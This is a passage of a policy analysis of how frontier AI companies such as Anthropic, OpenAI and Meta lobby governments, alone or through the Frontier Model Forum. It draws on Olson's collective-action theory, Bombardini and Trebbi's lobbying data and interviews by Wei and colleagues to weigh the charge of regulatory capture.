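There is better evidence that companies can follow one another's example, whatever the reason. In the Seoul commitments, 16 companies promised to act on an idea that Anthropic had been among the first to adopt. Companies may also follow one another in weakening their commitments, as the later retreat from promises to pause suggests.

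### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. He wrote that the requirements were fixed costs, which big labs can absorb more easily, and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September he had already suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off the new push for AI reform, was "orchestrated", according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

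*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition of regulatory capture, which requires a policy that results from industry influence and harms the public interest. A proposal that Congress has not adopted can't meet that definition yet, and a costly rule that protected the public well wouldn't meet it either.

Sacks has a point about fixed costs. An audit that costs $5 million a year would take 5% of revenue at a company that earns $100 million, but only 0.05% at one that earns $10 billion. The effect on competition therefore depends largely on who has to pay. If the law applied only to developers that spend enormous sums on training, a startup adapting a small model would be exempt. One expert told Wei and colleagues that the worry about barriers to entry makes little sense for training runs that cost a billion dollars. But VandeHei and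 Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and modify. A law that covered these would be more vulnerable to Sacks's criticism.

A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because it costs them little and forces competitors to catch up. This suspicion fits Anthropic quite well, since it was already working with embedded evaluators when Amodei proposed them for everyone. But Amodei's speed limit would also restrict Anthropic, and companies with the best models have the most to lose from having to wait to use them.

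The charge would probably have been no weaker if the Forum had made the proposal. Startups would have faced six large companies instead of one, and Aidan Gomez of Cohere had already called the plan for a Standards Authority a cartel.

### Why firms lobby together or alone

The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic explanation of why joint lobbying is difficult in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If lobbying wins a benefit for a whole industry, firms that contributed nothing enjoy it too. A campaign that costs $3 million and brings each of six firms $1 million would be worthwhile for the group, but no firm would pay for it alone, and each would rather let the others pay.

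Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones. In a small group, one member may gain enough from a shared benefit to fund it alone, and the others notice if someone doesn't contribute. Groups can also offer some benefits only to members, which gives firms a reason to join. The Forum has all these advantages, with six members, dues that are trivial for most of them, and warnings about jailbreaks that outsiders don't get. So free-riding is probably not the main reason the Forum has remained small.

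Bombardini and Trebbi studied how American industries lobby. They identified the money spent on trade policy in federal disclosure reports from 1999 to 2001, matched the firms and associations to their industries, and calculated the share of each industry's spending that came from individual firms.

In about 40% to 55% of industries, individual firms did more than 90% of the lobbying, while associations did more than 90% in another 15% to 20%. Bombardini and Trebbi found that competitive industries lobbied more through associations, and industries in which four firms produced most of the output lobbied more individually. One might expect the reverse, because free-riding should be worst where there are many competing firms.

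Firms also tended to lobby individually more in industries with distinctive products, where customers couldn't switch as easily. Their estimated tendency to do so was 18 to 28 percentage points higher than in other industries. The effect on the observed share of individual lobbying was smaller, about four to six points, because the statistical method accounts for shares being limited to between 0% and 100%.

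They explain this with tariffs. Suppose a domestic producer persuades the government to put a $10 tariff on the foreign version of its product. The producer can now charge up to $10 more. Customers will pay that if the product is distinctive, but if other domestic producers sell nearly the same thing, customers will buy from them and the tariff is worth little. In that case, the producer does better if the whole industry gets a tariff and all prices rise together. Joint lobbying can therefore be worthwhile, even though, as Olson argued, firms contribute less than they would if they cared about the industry as a whole.

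Frontier AI partly fits both patterns. A few companies dominate the market, as in the industries where firms lobbied alone. But many customers can switch from one company's model to another's fairly easily, which should favour joint lobbying.

A more important difference between AI regulation and tariffs is that AI companies disagree about whether they want a law at all. In the tariff model, every domestic producer wants protection and only has to decide how to ask for it. That disagreement among AI companies may explain why Amodei made a general proposal in his own name, although Bombardini and Trebbi cite survey evidence that firms mostly lobby together on general laws.

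In an earlier version of their paper, Bombardini and Trebbi found that industries which lobbied through associations got more trade protection than those whose firms mostly lobbied individually. They left the reason open. This is the best statistical evidence that associations influence governments more than firms lobbying alone, but industries may lobby together because they already agree, and that agreement could be what persuades governments.

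### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei and colleagues studied AI policy directly, with a focus on the US. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with experts including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed the experts a list of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

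| Form of influence | Interviews in which experts named it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by promoting default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The social or intellectual status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

The sample is small, and experts outside the companies can only report what they have seen or heard. Their answers also predate the Forum's main publications and the proposals of 2026. Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They worried more about weak or absent regulation than about excessive rules that protect large companies, so Sacks's concern was a minority one in this group.

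Some of the findings suggest that firms benefit from acting in their own names. One expert described an AI executive whose many relationships and outgoing personality gave the company more of a voice. Another thought politicians like being close to "the cool tech CEO". The Forum has not tried to replicate this personal appeal, which an association can't easily do.

Others favour associations. An expert at a technical research organisation called industry consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence", because governments often defer to it. Lobbying by a trade association can create the impression of consensus. But in the same interviews, two European experts thought that large companies may have more control over an association's decisions. Each member has one director on the Forum's board, so this is less of a problem among the members than for companies outside.

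### Can the Forum speak for the industry?

The case for associations depends partly on legitimacy, since six competitors who agree are more credible than one firm. An association also saves officials the work of comparing six positions. But both advantages require the members to agree, and on regulation they often haven't:

| Issue | More favourable | Opposed or critical |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024 | Anthropic, after amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
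| Signing the EU's code of practice, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Meta |
| A FINRA-style standards body, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Meta's Mark Zuckerberg |

The firms divide differently from issue to issue. Anthropic broke with the others in 2024, when it told California's governor that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs, and Meta did so on the European code. The Forum could not have taken a position on either without contradicting a member, and a member that lost the argument could still have used its own lobbyists. So having an association does not give the industry one voice on the most important laws.

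Open models are a difficult subject for similar reasons. Anthropic or OpenAI could manage a rule that requires developers to monitor how people use a model, but a firm that gives away its weights, as Meta did, would find it nearly impossible to follow. Officials who ask the industry whether such a rule is practical will get different answers, and they should hear all of them, because a joint answer could hide a conflict that matters for the decision.

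Technical detail is a better reason to have an association. Competitors can agree on how to describe a jailbreak or test a biology model without agreeing on which laws they want. Experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed often mentioned that companies know much more than governments about advanced models. Knowledge pooled from six companies is also harder for one of them to distort. The risk is that a technically impressive brief from the Forum could move the discussion away from questions such as whether companies should release a model at all. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies like to argue about technical details because officials are at a disadvantage there.

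### How serious are the weaknesses?

Critics of industry associations expect them to settle on what the least willing member will accept. The Forum's work on frameworks partly supports this view, since it describes members' practices without identifying the best ones. Amodei's proposal for a government power to block training would be very unlikely to win approval from a board that includes Meta. The problem is smaller where members' interests coincide. All six gain from stopping other developers from copying their models, and the Forum has been unusually direct in asking Congress to act on this.

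Rivalry is also a problem when the firms act individually. When OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure and Anthropic objects, outsiders can't easily tell whether the disagreement is scientific or commercial. Each company may prefer a measure on which a limit would hurt its competitors more. Their public argument has been useful, because anyone can now read Kaplan's criticisms, including officials who might have adopted the measure without noticing its faults. In a private working group, the same criticisms might have led to a better proposal or to none.

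The Forum's small staff is its easiest weakness to fix. Its members lend it specialists and could pay for more employees. The firms spend much more on their own representation, which suggests that they don't expect a larger Forum to get them what they want from governments. They may be right about laws, but the Forum could help with measurement. A capability limit needs a measure that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors all accept. The Forum could test several measures on its members' models and publish how easily a company could game each one.
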